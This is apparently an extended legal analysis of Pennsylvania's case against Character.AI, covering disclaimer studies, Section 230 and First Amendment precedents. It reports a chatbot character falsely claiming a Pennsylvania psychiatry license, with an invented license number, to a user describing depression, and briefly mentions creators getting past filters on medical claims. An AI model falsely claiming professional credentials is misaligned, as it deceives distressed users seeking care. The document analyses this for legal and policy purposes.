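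On that account, "not a real person" should have little effect on Emilie's users. The instruction to treat her words as fiction might have more, at least on someone who didn't come to the site to play. But that instruction is general, whereas the British disclosure described the particular chatbot and what it was about to do. Even that disclosure left half of the persuasive effect in place. Changing an opinion about public policy is also quite different from believing that a chatbot is licensed.

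Spearing and colleagues also tested whether people used the misleading article in their own reasoning about taxes. ChatGPT's disclaimer had no detectable effect on this, and here the evidence for no effect was fairly good. The longer passage had lowered trust, but it did not significantly change people's use of the article either. People can apparently accept a warning about a source and still rely on its information.

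In a second experiment, with 620 people, a note after the article explained why fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading. The note reduced people's reliance on the article (a standardized effect of 0.36). When people also read a warning about AI before the article, the article no longer had a detectable influence. Unlike Character.AI's general notice, the note addressed specific claims.

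People may take a warning more seriously when their health is at stake. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, fifteen short exchanges in which a chatbot advised on problems such as chest pain and rashes. Depending on the exchange, about 50% to 89% said they would seek a second opinion after the seven with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 88% after the eight without one.

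The overlap is large, but this was not a proper test of disclaimers. Their wording varied, and they appeared with different problems and different advice, some of it wrong. Participants were also predicting their own behavior in imaginary situations. The clearest result was that they trusted inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale, presumably because they knew enough to doubt some of it. Patients are much less able to judge a license number by common sense, because an invented one looks as plausible as a real one.

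Fewer of these studies measure actual behavior. The best example, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), reports that people edited AI-written paragraphs expressing their political views about 23% of the time. Warnings, such as one that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, did not reliably change that rate. Participants seem to have accepted the distortion in return for clearer prose.

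A patient could likewise agree with an advice disclaimer and still rely on a chatbot when deciding whether to see a doctor. *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* reports open-ended survey answers about chatbots that act as physicians. Twenty-three people wrote that these chatbots should never replace a professional diagnosis, and 19 wrote that a chatbot had helped them decide whether to seek treatment or how urgently.

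*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites some studies in which disclaimers made people more cautious and less dependent on AI, and others in which experienced users ignored them. Character.AI can therefore argue that disclaimers sometimes work, but the evidence does not support its stronger assumption that a user who was given a warning can be presumed to have acted on it.

### What a claimed credential adds

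Users also have to weigh a notice on Character.AI against the claim it is meant to correct. Patients usually can't judge medical advice themselves, so they look at who is giving it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that correct mistakes, gave its expert chatbot the title "Dr." because earlier research had found that people's beliefs change more when a source shows signs of expertise.

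*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) is the most helpful study for the company. In it, 1,502 American adults saw health advice attributed to a licensed human nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, they rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 for the human, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT, so the professional title gave the AI nurse no advantage over ChatGPT. They also thought the human nurse was more competent than the AI nurse, with a standardized difference of 0.58.

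This suggests that once people understand they are dealing with software, a medical title adds little to their trust. But the participants knew the source because the researchers told them and removed anyone who couldn't identify it, so the result describes people who had already understood a notice. They still rated the AI nurse's competence above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also never described the AI nurse as having a license of its own.

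People more skeptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). They may also be the people most inclined to consult a chatbot instead of a doctor.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, found a different result in a study of 491 people in China. Participants read about either "DocAI", built for medical consultation, or "ChatAI", a general chatbot, but didn't use either system. The medical label made them more willing to use the system and less worried about its risks. Each effect was small, accounting for roughly 3% to 5% of the variation in answers.

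The label improved attitudes most, by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, among people who had first read about the dangers of AI health advice and then seen a good review from an earlier user. If that pattern is real, a general warning might lead some worried patients to look for a credential, which Emilie would supply. But the pattern rests on a small statistical interaction in a study of imaginary products, so I would not rely on it much.

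### Warnings in the chatbot's own replies

A chatbot can also give the warning itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often general-purpose models do so. They asked each model 500 medical questions, based on what patients search for online, three times each. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer if it said that the model was an AI or not qualified to give medical advice, but not if it only suggested seeing a doctor.

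The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the rate also fell between later generations, from 12.4% in 2023 to 7.5% in 2024. Disclaimers were once much more common in answers to mental health questions, where GPT-3.5 Turbo included them 80.7% of the time.

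*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found a higher rate in a newer count. Of 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models, 11% included a disclaimer and 85% recommended seeing a professional. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers. The questions, models and counting method differed from those in the earlier count, so the higher rate does not show that disclaimers are becoming more common again. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found frequent but inconsistent disclaimers, which seemed to depend more on changes to the chatbots than on the patient's complaint.

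By comparison, Character.AI's fiction disclaimer is dependable because the site displays it whatever the model writes. The company needs this more than its rivals do, since Diep found that models in a professional role often don't disclose that they are AI. But all these studies count warnings without measuring their effect on readers. If disclaimers have little effect, their disappearance may not have misled many people.

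### People who know and confide anyway

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, have argued that reminding users that a chatbot is not human can do harm. Their opinion paper appeared in February 2026, after states such as New York and California had required chatbots to give these reminders regularly. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their argument.

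People in relationships with chatbots know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Since confiding strengthens attachment, reminding users that the chatbot isn't human might deepen the bond the reminder is meant to weaken. It could also hurt people who have no other company, by pointing out that their only source of support isn't a person. Researchers fear that, in the worst case, it could encourage a suicidal user to try to join the chatbot in its own reality.

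*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed users over time and found that willingness to confide in AI companions can increase attachment and dependence. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* draws on accounts from Character.AI users, many of whom value the absence of other people. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* describes companion users as somewhere between belief and make-believe. One of them, Tim, talked about his companion with an irony that suggests he didn't mean all of it literally.

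But none of these studies tested whether reminders cause the harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo present it as a risk, think it depends on the conversation, and call for research on when and how to remind people. Some evidence also suggests that labels affect closeness. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found this advantage only when people thought the AI was human. That experiment used prewritten answers from invented students, so its results may apply more to first meetings than to a companion someone has used for two years.

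Another reply is that some users lack the knowledge the argument depends on. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not understand a chatbot's limits as a therapist, such as its inability to provide care in a crisis. They could learn about those limits from a notice.

The argument also applies much less to licenses than to companionship. Reminding a lonely user again that his friend isn't real might hurt him, but it is harder to see how learning that a psychiatrist character has no license would. Character Technologies could cite the paper against laws that require constant reminders, but citing it in the Pennsylvania case would be risky because the paper starts from the premise that users can know what a chatbot is and still depend on it.

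### Testing Character.AI's own notices

A direct test would use a copy of Character.AI's chat page and a psychiatrist character with scripted replies. Researchers would separately recruit regular role-players and adults who have looked online for mental health help. Each participant would ask the character whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania. The character would be randomly assigned either to claim a license and give an invented number or to say it had none. The page would show no notice, the fiction disclaimer alone, both of the company's notices as they normally appear, or a correction right beside the answer.

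The participants would first choose between the character's assessment and a list of real clinics, as a measure of behavior. They would then say whether they expected the state's records to show a license for this doctor. Someone who is only playing along can answer no to that question without leaving the story. Last, they would pick out the notice they had seen from several invented ones, to catch false memories. With 2,000 role-players and 2,000 people from the other group, each split into eight combinations of about 250, the experiment could detect an effect as large as that of the British disclosure of the chatbot's instructions. The researchers would have to tell everyone afterwards that the license was fake.

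It would help Character.AI's defense if, with its usual notices on the page, hardly anyone expected to find the character's claimed license in the state's records. If a sizable minority of the people seeking help still expected to find it, the notices would probably fail the consumer-protection standard for misleading claims. It's also possible that almost nobody would believe the character even without a notice. That would support the company's claim that its users understand they are in a fiction, but they would understand this because of the role-play, not the disclaimer.

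## User-created characters and who is responsible for their words

Besides the disclaimers, which concern what Emilie's words meant, the company's other main point is that users create the characters. If the words belonged to the user who made Emilie, Character Technologies could argue that it never claimed a license and that federal law protects it from a suit over someone else's claim.

### Who wrote what

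The petition has support for both sides. The Pennsylvania Department of State alleges that users create characters that "can be trained to have a specific personality", which makes the user sound like the author. But it also calls the model "Respondent's LLM", meaning the company's large language model, and notes that such models generate content "autonomously" in response to prompts.

The model wrote every reply the investigator received, but people probably supplied some of the ideas.

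| Words or claims | Probable source of the idea | Who composed the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." | Emilie's creator | Emilie's creator |
| Depression and an assessment | The creator's description and the investigator's symptoms | The model |
| Imperial College London, seven years of practice, British registration | The creator or the model | The model |
| "I actually am licensed in PA" | The investigator's question and the model | The model |
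| License number PS306189 | The model | The model |

The most important missing evidence is the character definition. If it included a Pennsylvania license, the last two rows of the table would change. That seems unlikely because few creators on the site write long definitions, but Emilie was much more popular than the typical character and may have had a more diligent creator.

The greeting that opened the chat and the instructions that the company adds to a creator's text are also missing. The company presumably has all of this on its servers, and the Board could demand it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over relevant evidence.

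### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. Its central sentence, which Reason quotes, provides that no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue that person but not Meta, which owns the site. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws. It has an exception for federal criminal law but none for state licensing law, so it could defeat Pennsylvania's suit.

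A court deciding whether the law applies asks three questions:

1. Does the defendant provide an "interactive computer service"? The definition covers services that give many users access to a computer server, so Character.AI almost certainly qualifies.
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information? A charge of holding forth as a doctor in a written chat probably does, because the offense consists of saying something.
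3. Did somebody else provide that information?

Most of the dispute would be about the last question. As Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, the statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. The same words can therefore have two providers, and a company that helped create them loses its protection for them even if a user helped too.

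Shared authorship is therefore a poor defense. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) argues that neither the user nor the chatbot is solely responsible for a chatbot's output. That would weaken Character Technologies' position, because Section 230 protects the company only if the words are entirely someone else's. One court recently applied the same rule to LiveRamp, whose online marketplace sells files on people. The court denied protection because LiveRamp was at least partly responsible for creating the files, according to Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026).

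But "in part" can't include every contribution, or a website would lose protection just for providing a text box. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the leading case on the limit, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, in 2008. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. It made users disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination.

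The court ruled that the site was not protected for its required questions or the filtering based on them, because it had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. The site was protected for its "Additional Comments" box, where users could write whatever they liked and some wrote openly discriminatory comments.

Character.AI's creation form resembles the comments box because users enter a name and a description but don't have to create a doctor. Section 230 would therefore probably defeat a claim based only on Emilie's listing, even though "Doctor of psychiatry" closely fits the Medical Practice Act's ban on medical titles.

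Users write the characters' descriptions, but the company's model writes their replies. The *Roommates.com* judges gave the example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a user's message that someone "did not steal the artwork". The editor has created the libel and loses protection for it. Something similar happened with the Consumer Federation of America's test character. Its creator's description truthfully said it had no license, but the company's model generated replies claiming it did.

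### The Third Circuit's TikTok decision

Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her For You page. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, revived much of it. The court said Section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's speech, but not for its own. It held that TikTok's recommendation was the company's own "expressive activity", TeachPrivacy reports.

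That holding is controversial. The digital rights group EFF argued that every other federal appeals court to consider the issue has protected a service's editorial decisions about users' posts. But the Board could win without the controversial part, because it needs only the principle that a service is responsible for its own speech. A sentence written by the company's model is a better example of a service's own speech than a ranking of other people's videos.

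The holding on recommendations would also do little to make the company responsible for Emilie's listing, because the investigator found Emilie by searching for "psychiatry". In a footnote, the judges suggested the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video through a search.

The Commonwealth Court doesn't have to follow the Third Circuit's decision in *Anderson*. On questions of federal law, a state court must follow only the US Supreme Court and higher courts in its own state. Pennsylvania's appellate judges often follow the Third Circuit anyway, partly so that people can't get a different answer by choosing between state and federal court.

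The US Supreme Court hasn't decided whether Section 230 covers text written by AI. In a 2023 hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it does not, because AI "generates poetry" and so does more than select or analyze existing content. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes the remark, which has no legal force.

State courts have disagreed about how far Section 230 reaches. In 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts read it so narrowly, in the state's suit against Meta, that Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) questioned whether any protection was left there. A Kentucky judge let that state's suit against TikTok continue, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*. Kentucky, like Pennsylvania, is seeking an injunction. However, the Massachusetts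 and Kentucky suits concern the design of social media apps and what the companies said about them, not chatbot text.

### Rulings on text written by AI

The closest ruling on Section 230 came on March 24, 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors lost money in a Chinese stock scam after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that rewrites and illustrates ads with generative AI.

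A Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement aimed at people "interested in making 10% weekly returns". It produced versions with those words, but also added lines about escaping a life of "living paycheck to paycheck" through a "proven system". Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' ideas. But he wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*), and he refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

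On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit by people whose likenesses scammers had used to fake endorsements in similar advertisements. The plaintiffs had complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, and he held that Section 230 protects a company that distributes fraudulent words written entirely by others.

Emilie's claim to be licensed looks more like the advertisements in *Bouck*. A user supplied "Doctor of psychiatry", and the model added the claim of a license and a license number. Character Technologies may have been more involved than Meta, because an advertiser chooses to run an advertisement, while Emilie's creator never saw the model's reply.

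*Bouck* is weak authority, though. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that Seeborg was assuming the investors' allegations were true and that his decision doesn't bind other courts. In June he dismissed the case because of the same argument the investors had used to overcome Section 230. If Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal law barred the investors from bringing it under state law. Pennsylvania doesn't face that problem, since evidence that the company's model wrote the license claim would help the Board both overcome Section 230 and prove a violation.

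The company's best reply would be that its model is a neutral tool that turns users' ideas into dialogue. According to GZERO Media, the lawyer Jess Miers has argued that a chatbot's output depends entirely on what users tell it to do. Some courts have protected algorithms that sort users' posts without regard to their content. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) notes that the same reasoning might cover a chatbot that neutrally processes what users type. Emilie was a psychiatrist only because her creator made her one, and she mentioned Pennsylvania only because the investigator asked.

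This argument is strongest when the output repeats or rearranges what people supplied. Baughman (2026) argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that it fails when a model invents a false fact. She represents a man suing Google over such an invention, so she has an interest in the answer. But her point fits the license number, which neither the investigator nor, as far as anyone outside the company knows, the creator had supplied. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it doesn't protect a company from liability for text its chatbot creates.

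Baughman's client, the activist Robby Starbuck, alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, go ahead (Adams, 2026). The ruling does not settle who authored the output. Google had argued in its motion that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged damages, publication or actual malice (knowing or reckless falsehood). It did not rely on Section 230, and assumed for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory. Google also mentioned a disclaimer about its AI's accuracy, but Starbuck had left it out of his complaint, much as the Board left Character.AI's notices out of the petition.

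A court in Munich went further on May 28, 2026, when it issued a preliminary injunction over false claims in Google's AI-written search summaries and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google had argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and could check the linked sources. According to Spill's *Large libel models ruling in Germany allowing liability against Google AI*, the court held that being able to disprove a statement doesn't usually excuse the party that made it. Connor reported that Google said it would appeal. The decision shows how easily a court can attribute a model's words to its operator when no statute like Section 230 prevents it, although German law has no authority in Pennsylvania and a search summary is not a role-play.

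### Whether the company has used Section 230

Character Technologies did not invoke Section 230 in the suit over the death of Megan Garcia's son, according to Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on the case against the company. He told Nolan in October 2025 that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defense probably doesn't work for chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that the company's first motion to dismiss relied on the First Amendment instead.

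Furlong was on the other side, and the company may have had tactical reasons for its choice. Claiming free speech protection for a chatbot's output while attributing that output to somebody else is awkward, though EFF argues that a service can have both free speech and Section 230 protection. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of the company raising Section 230 in Pennsylvania or any other case. In its press statement about Emilie, the company called the characters "user-created", which is how a Section 230 defense would begin, but did not mention the law.

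### Allowing Emilie to pose as a doctor

Even if Section 230 doesn't apply, the Board has to prove that Character Technologies broke the Medical Practice Act. In its petition, the Board gives two accounts of how the company did so: by "allowing" a character to hold itself out as a doctor, and by practicing medicine itself "through the use of" its AI system.

Cooley said the crux of the case was that the company allowed its chatbot to pose as a psychiatrist. That accusation is harder to fit to the Act, though it sounds more modest. None of the four prohibitions mentions allowing a violation. The accusation also implies that someone else committed the violation, and it is hard to say who. The model is not a legal person, and Emilie's creator wrote a title but took no part in the chat and probably never mentioned Pennsylvania.

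The "allowing" account is also more vulnerable to Section 230, because it treats the company as a host that failed to supervise. In a Delaware case about a man who used Snapchat to reach a child, the court held that Section 230 bars claims that a service failed to "monitor, screen, or regulate" other people's communications, however the plaintiff words them (quoted in Goldman, *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*).

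The account does let the Board use evidence of what the company knew. Cooley warns that regulators may cite a company's own disclaimers to show that it knew the law, and Character.AI's advice disclaimer would be particularly useful for this. But if the law attributed Emilie's words to her creator, the company's knowledge might not matter, because courts have applied Section 230 to services that knew about unlawful posts, as a federal appeals court did for AOL in 1997.

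### Practicing through a machine

The accusation that the company itself practiced medicine avoids most of these problems. As a corporation, Character Technologies probably counts as a "person" that can violate the Act. Alston & Bird reports that California's attorney general takes a similar view of that state's law, which bars corporations and other "artificial legal entities" from practicing medicine.

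Attributing the chatbot's words to the company is harder. The Board alleges that "the character" purports to hold a license and that the company doesn't have one, but it never explains why the character's claim should count as the company's. The company could argue that Emilie claimed only that she herself was licensed, and that nobody reading the chat would think the company was a psychiatrist.

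A man without a license who answers patients' letters as "Dr. Jones" is holding himself forth as a doctor, even though Jones doesn't exist. Character.AI could reply that this man wants his patients to believe in Jones, while it tells its users that Emilie is fictional. That would be a reasonable reply, but it relies on the character being fictional, not on the user who made her being responsible for what she says.

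A court could attribute the words to the company by treating the model as its tool, just as a clinic would be responsible for a recorded message that falsely claimed its staff were licensed. A model's sentences are less predictable than a recording, and no employee of Character Technologies chose the words "licensed in PA". But the company did select the model, train it further and set it to answer the public as whatever character a user had described.

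Courts have been unreceptive to companies that blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about refunds, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Bouck*, Meta said it couldn't have known the advertisements were fraudulent because its review was automated. Seeborg called this response "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Both cases differ somewhat from Emilie's. Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline about its own policies, and Seeborg was discussing what Meta knew rather than what it said.

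It may also be unclear which person is responsible for a machine's actions. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that under the federal hacking law, it is a person, not an AI agent, who accesses a computer. Techdirt noted that the challenge is working out which person. In Emilie's case, it could be the creator, the investigator, the developer of any open-weight model the chatbot was built on, or Character Technologies. The developer didn't run the chat, and the investigator only asked questions. The creator had some influence through the listing and perhaps the definition, but only Character Technologies controlled both the model and the service it ran on.

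Character.AI could compare itself to the maker of a word processor, which isn't responsible when someone types a fake diploma. The comparison is fair if the user supplies the false claim, but not if the chatbot adds a license number that the user didn't provide.

### If the creator had written something else

The company's defense would be much stronger if Emilie's creator had written in the definition that she was licensed in Pennsylvania under license number PS306189, and the model had repeated this when the investigator asked. Goldman reads *Bouck* as denying protection to newly generated material, as opposed to text that a model copies word for word from a user. A court could then see the model as passing on the creator's false claim, and Section 230 might well bar the Board's suit.

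The defense might still fail. The model would have taken the license from the character's definition and given it to a particular person in answer to his question, which is more than displaying a post. The Board could also try suing the creator, who would have invented the false claim, though the creator could answer that writing a part for a chatbot is not holding oneself out as anything. If the creator had worked around a filter on medical claims, the company would look even less responsible. The Reason article discusses sparing developers when users deliberately get past their safeguards.

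Suppose the creator had written only "a kind doctor". That description is as lawful as a character in a novel, and it doesn't mention Pennsylvania. If the model then claimed to be licensed there, the company could hardly argue that another person had provided the claim. It could still argue that a doctor in a story would naturally have a license, but the model would have drawn that inference on its own, and a service loses its protection through that kind of contribution.

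A creator might also write "a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania" and leave the model to invent a license number. Because courts apply Section 230 to particular pieces of information, the company might be protected from liability for the claim of being licensed but not for the number. Separating the two would be a little artificial, since the investigator read them as parts of one answer, but the number made the claim look checkable.

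On the public evidence, Emilie is closest to the kind doctor. Her creator gave her a specialty and cast the user as her patient, which makes the creator more responsible for the medical scene but not for her claim to be licensed. If her character definition mentions Pennsylvania, the company would have good reason to produce it.

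## Free speech and false claims of a license

If a court attributes Emilie's words to Character Technologies, Section 230 won't help the company, but the First Amendment might. This part of the US Constitution prevents federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. There are no public reports of the company raising it against Pennsylvania. It did so in Florida, in the suit over the death of Megan Garcia's son, and its reasoning there would extend to Emilie roughly like this:

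1. A character's replies are speech, or at least users have a right to receive them.
2. The First Amendment protects fiction, including the false things that fictional people say.
3. A state therefore may not punish a company because a fictional doctor claimed a license.

Each step is open to objection. The Florida court dealt mainly with whether a chatbot's replies are speech at all.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

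Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He chatted mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also with one presented as a "licensed CBT therapist". Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging negligence, a defective product and deceptive business practices, among other wrongs.

The company moved to dismiss the case in January 2025. Courthouse News quotes its central argument: "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bar such claims." Character.AI's lawyers compared the suit with earlier ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. They also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate the public's right to receive the characters' speech.

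In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, decided on May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. A party to a lawsuit usually can't rely on someone else's rights, but the Supreme Court had made exceptions for a beer seller whose young male customers the law treated unequally and for a lecturer who gave a contraceptive to an unmarried student. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could offer its users.

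The right to receive speech applies only if the chatbot's output is speech, and the company did worse on that question. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how it resembled them. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world. Conway wanted a similar explanation for chatbots.

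Conway took some guidance from a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett had imagined a social media company that tells an AI to remove "hateful" posts and lets it work out which ones are hateful, and asked whether any human being had then made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that AI's decisions than a human editor's, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

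Conway declined to decide whether the outputs were speech, but Courthouse News reported that she had said the company's language models "are not speech". The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, listed among the decision's lessons that the outputs "are not protected speech". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, described the ruling more carefully, highlighting the words "at this stage". The company could have made the argument again later, with evidence about how its characters work.

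The part of the ruling closest to Emilie's case concerns Florida's law against deceptive business practices. Garcia alleged that the company misled users into thinking its characters were real people, some of them licensed mental health professionals. Conway let the claim go ahead, though she noted that Garcia had not specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed. The allegations that he believed the characters were real and that their human-like design harmed him were enough. Conway therefore didn't have to decide whether a false claim to be licensed would have been enough by itself.

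She also limited the product claims to defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it, and rejected a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

The company wanted to appeal immediately, which federal courts allow that early in a case only in special circumstances. CDT and EFF, two digital rights groups, supported it in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), as did FIRE, a free speech organization, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). But Garcia agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google, according to a January 7, 2026, filing that Duffy reported on for CNN. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available.

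The agreement was "in principle" (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The settlement left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Even if Conway had decided that question, a federal trial judge's decision in Florida would not bind a Pennsylvania court.

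### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The best argument against calling a chatbot's output speech is that nobody meant to say it. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in support of Garcia that language models produce text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It pointed out that copyright law already denies protection to works that humans didn't create.

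*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from AEI, a conservative think tank, criticized Conway's ruling and described chatbots as responding to people with comments, answers and questions. That description is accurate, but it doesn't fully address the clinic's objection, which is about who is speaking.

The company's argument from its users' rights is a better answer to the claim that chatbot output is never speech. If that claim were true and a state banned chatbots from criticizing the governor, people who wanted to read that criticism would have no First Amendment complaint, which is hard to believe. In her ruling, Conway herself quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the amendment is written "in terms of 'speech,' not speakers".

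Barrett's example also fits Character.AI less well than Conway suggested. Barrett was discussing software that takes down other people's posts, while Emilie writes sentences for someone to read. People also helped shape Emilie by writing her listing and training the model. Nobody at the company chose her exact words, but the same is true of nearly everything its characters write, including stories that users value.

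So a court that fully considered the issue would probably treat at least some of the output as speech. That alone would not protect Character Technologies, because some speech can be punished. For example, a person can go to prison for making a fraudulent investment offer.

### Fiction, lies and impersonation

The First Amendment protects fiction, so Pennsylvania could not fine a game studio for creating a fictional surgeon with a state license on her office wall. The defense is weaker when applied to Emilie, because this principle protects her answer only if it was still part of a fiction when the investigator asked about his home state.

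If the answer wasn't fiction, the company could still argue that the Constitution sometimes protects lies. Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, said at a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the military. A federal law made that lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

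No single opinion had a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected just because they are false. The government had pointed to old laws against fraud and defamation and asked for a general power to punish falsehoods. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan applied a less demanding test, but also thought the law went too far, because it covered a boast to a stranger in a bar as well as a lie told for gain.

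Kennedy distinguished that kind of boast from lies that governments may punish. They may punish lies told to commit fraud or to obtain something of value, such as money or a job. They may also punish people who pretend to be government officials, because those laws protect the government's work and reputation. Breyer added that impersonation laws usually cover acts of impersonation rather than mere speech, and may require proof that someone was deceived into doing something.

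Emilie's claim is only partly like Alvarez's boast, but the similarities help the company and would make it hard for a prosecutor to prove fraud. The investigator paid nothing, the Board hasn't alleged that anyone acted on the claim, and the Medical Practice Act doesn't require proof that anyone did. There is also no evidence that anyone at the company meant to deceive the investigator.

But Alvarez wasn't offering the other people at the meeting anything that depended on his medal. Emilie had just told a man who described himself as depressed that she could assess whether medication might help him, and her claim to have a license gave him a reason to accept. The claim also meant that the state had checked her training and approved her. It relied on the government's authority much as a fake police badge does, which makes it closer to impersonation than to boasting.

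Kennedy also thought the government had a less restrictive remedy, such as publishing an online list of real medal winners so that anyone could expose a false claim. Character Technologies could argue that Pennsylvania already keeps license records the public can check. Checking them would have exposed PS306189 as a false license number. But this remedy helps less when a user is in distress and may not think to check, and it could mislead a user whose chatbot has given a real doctor's number, as WNEP reported one did.

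A court worried about *Alvarez* could avoid much of the conflict by reading the Medical Practice Act narrowly. If "hold forth" means inviting people to trust one's medical skill, as some of the old Pennsylvania decisions suggest, the Act doesn't cover actors or idle boasters, and what remains looks a lot like a ban on impersonation. The company would welcome that reading under state law, but it would also make the Act easier to defend under the Constitution. The company would then have to show that Emilie didn't invite people to trust its medical skill.

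### Professional speech

For years, many courts let states regulate what professionals tell their clients on the theory that advice is part of professional conduct. The Supreme Court cast doubt on that theory in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required some anti-abortion pregnancy centers to post notices that the state paid for abortions for low-income women. The state defended the rule as a regulation of "professional speech", but the Court refused to recognize such speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

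It did accept two narrower kinds of regulation. A state may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and it may regulate their conduct even if this incidentally affects what they say. The second kind includes requiring surgeons to describe an operation's risks before getting the patient's consent, since operating without consent would be an assault.

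Neither category saved Colorado's ban on conversion therapy in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the US Supreme Court decided 8 to 1 on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor who treats clients only by talking to them. Colorado barred counselors like her from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support. Lower courts had upheld the law under rational-basis review because they considered it a regulation of treatment.

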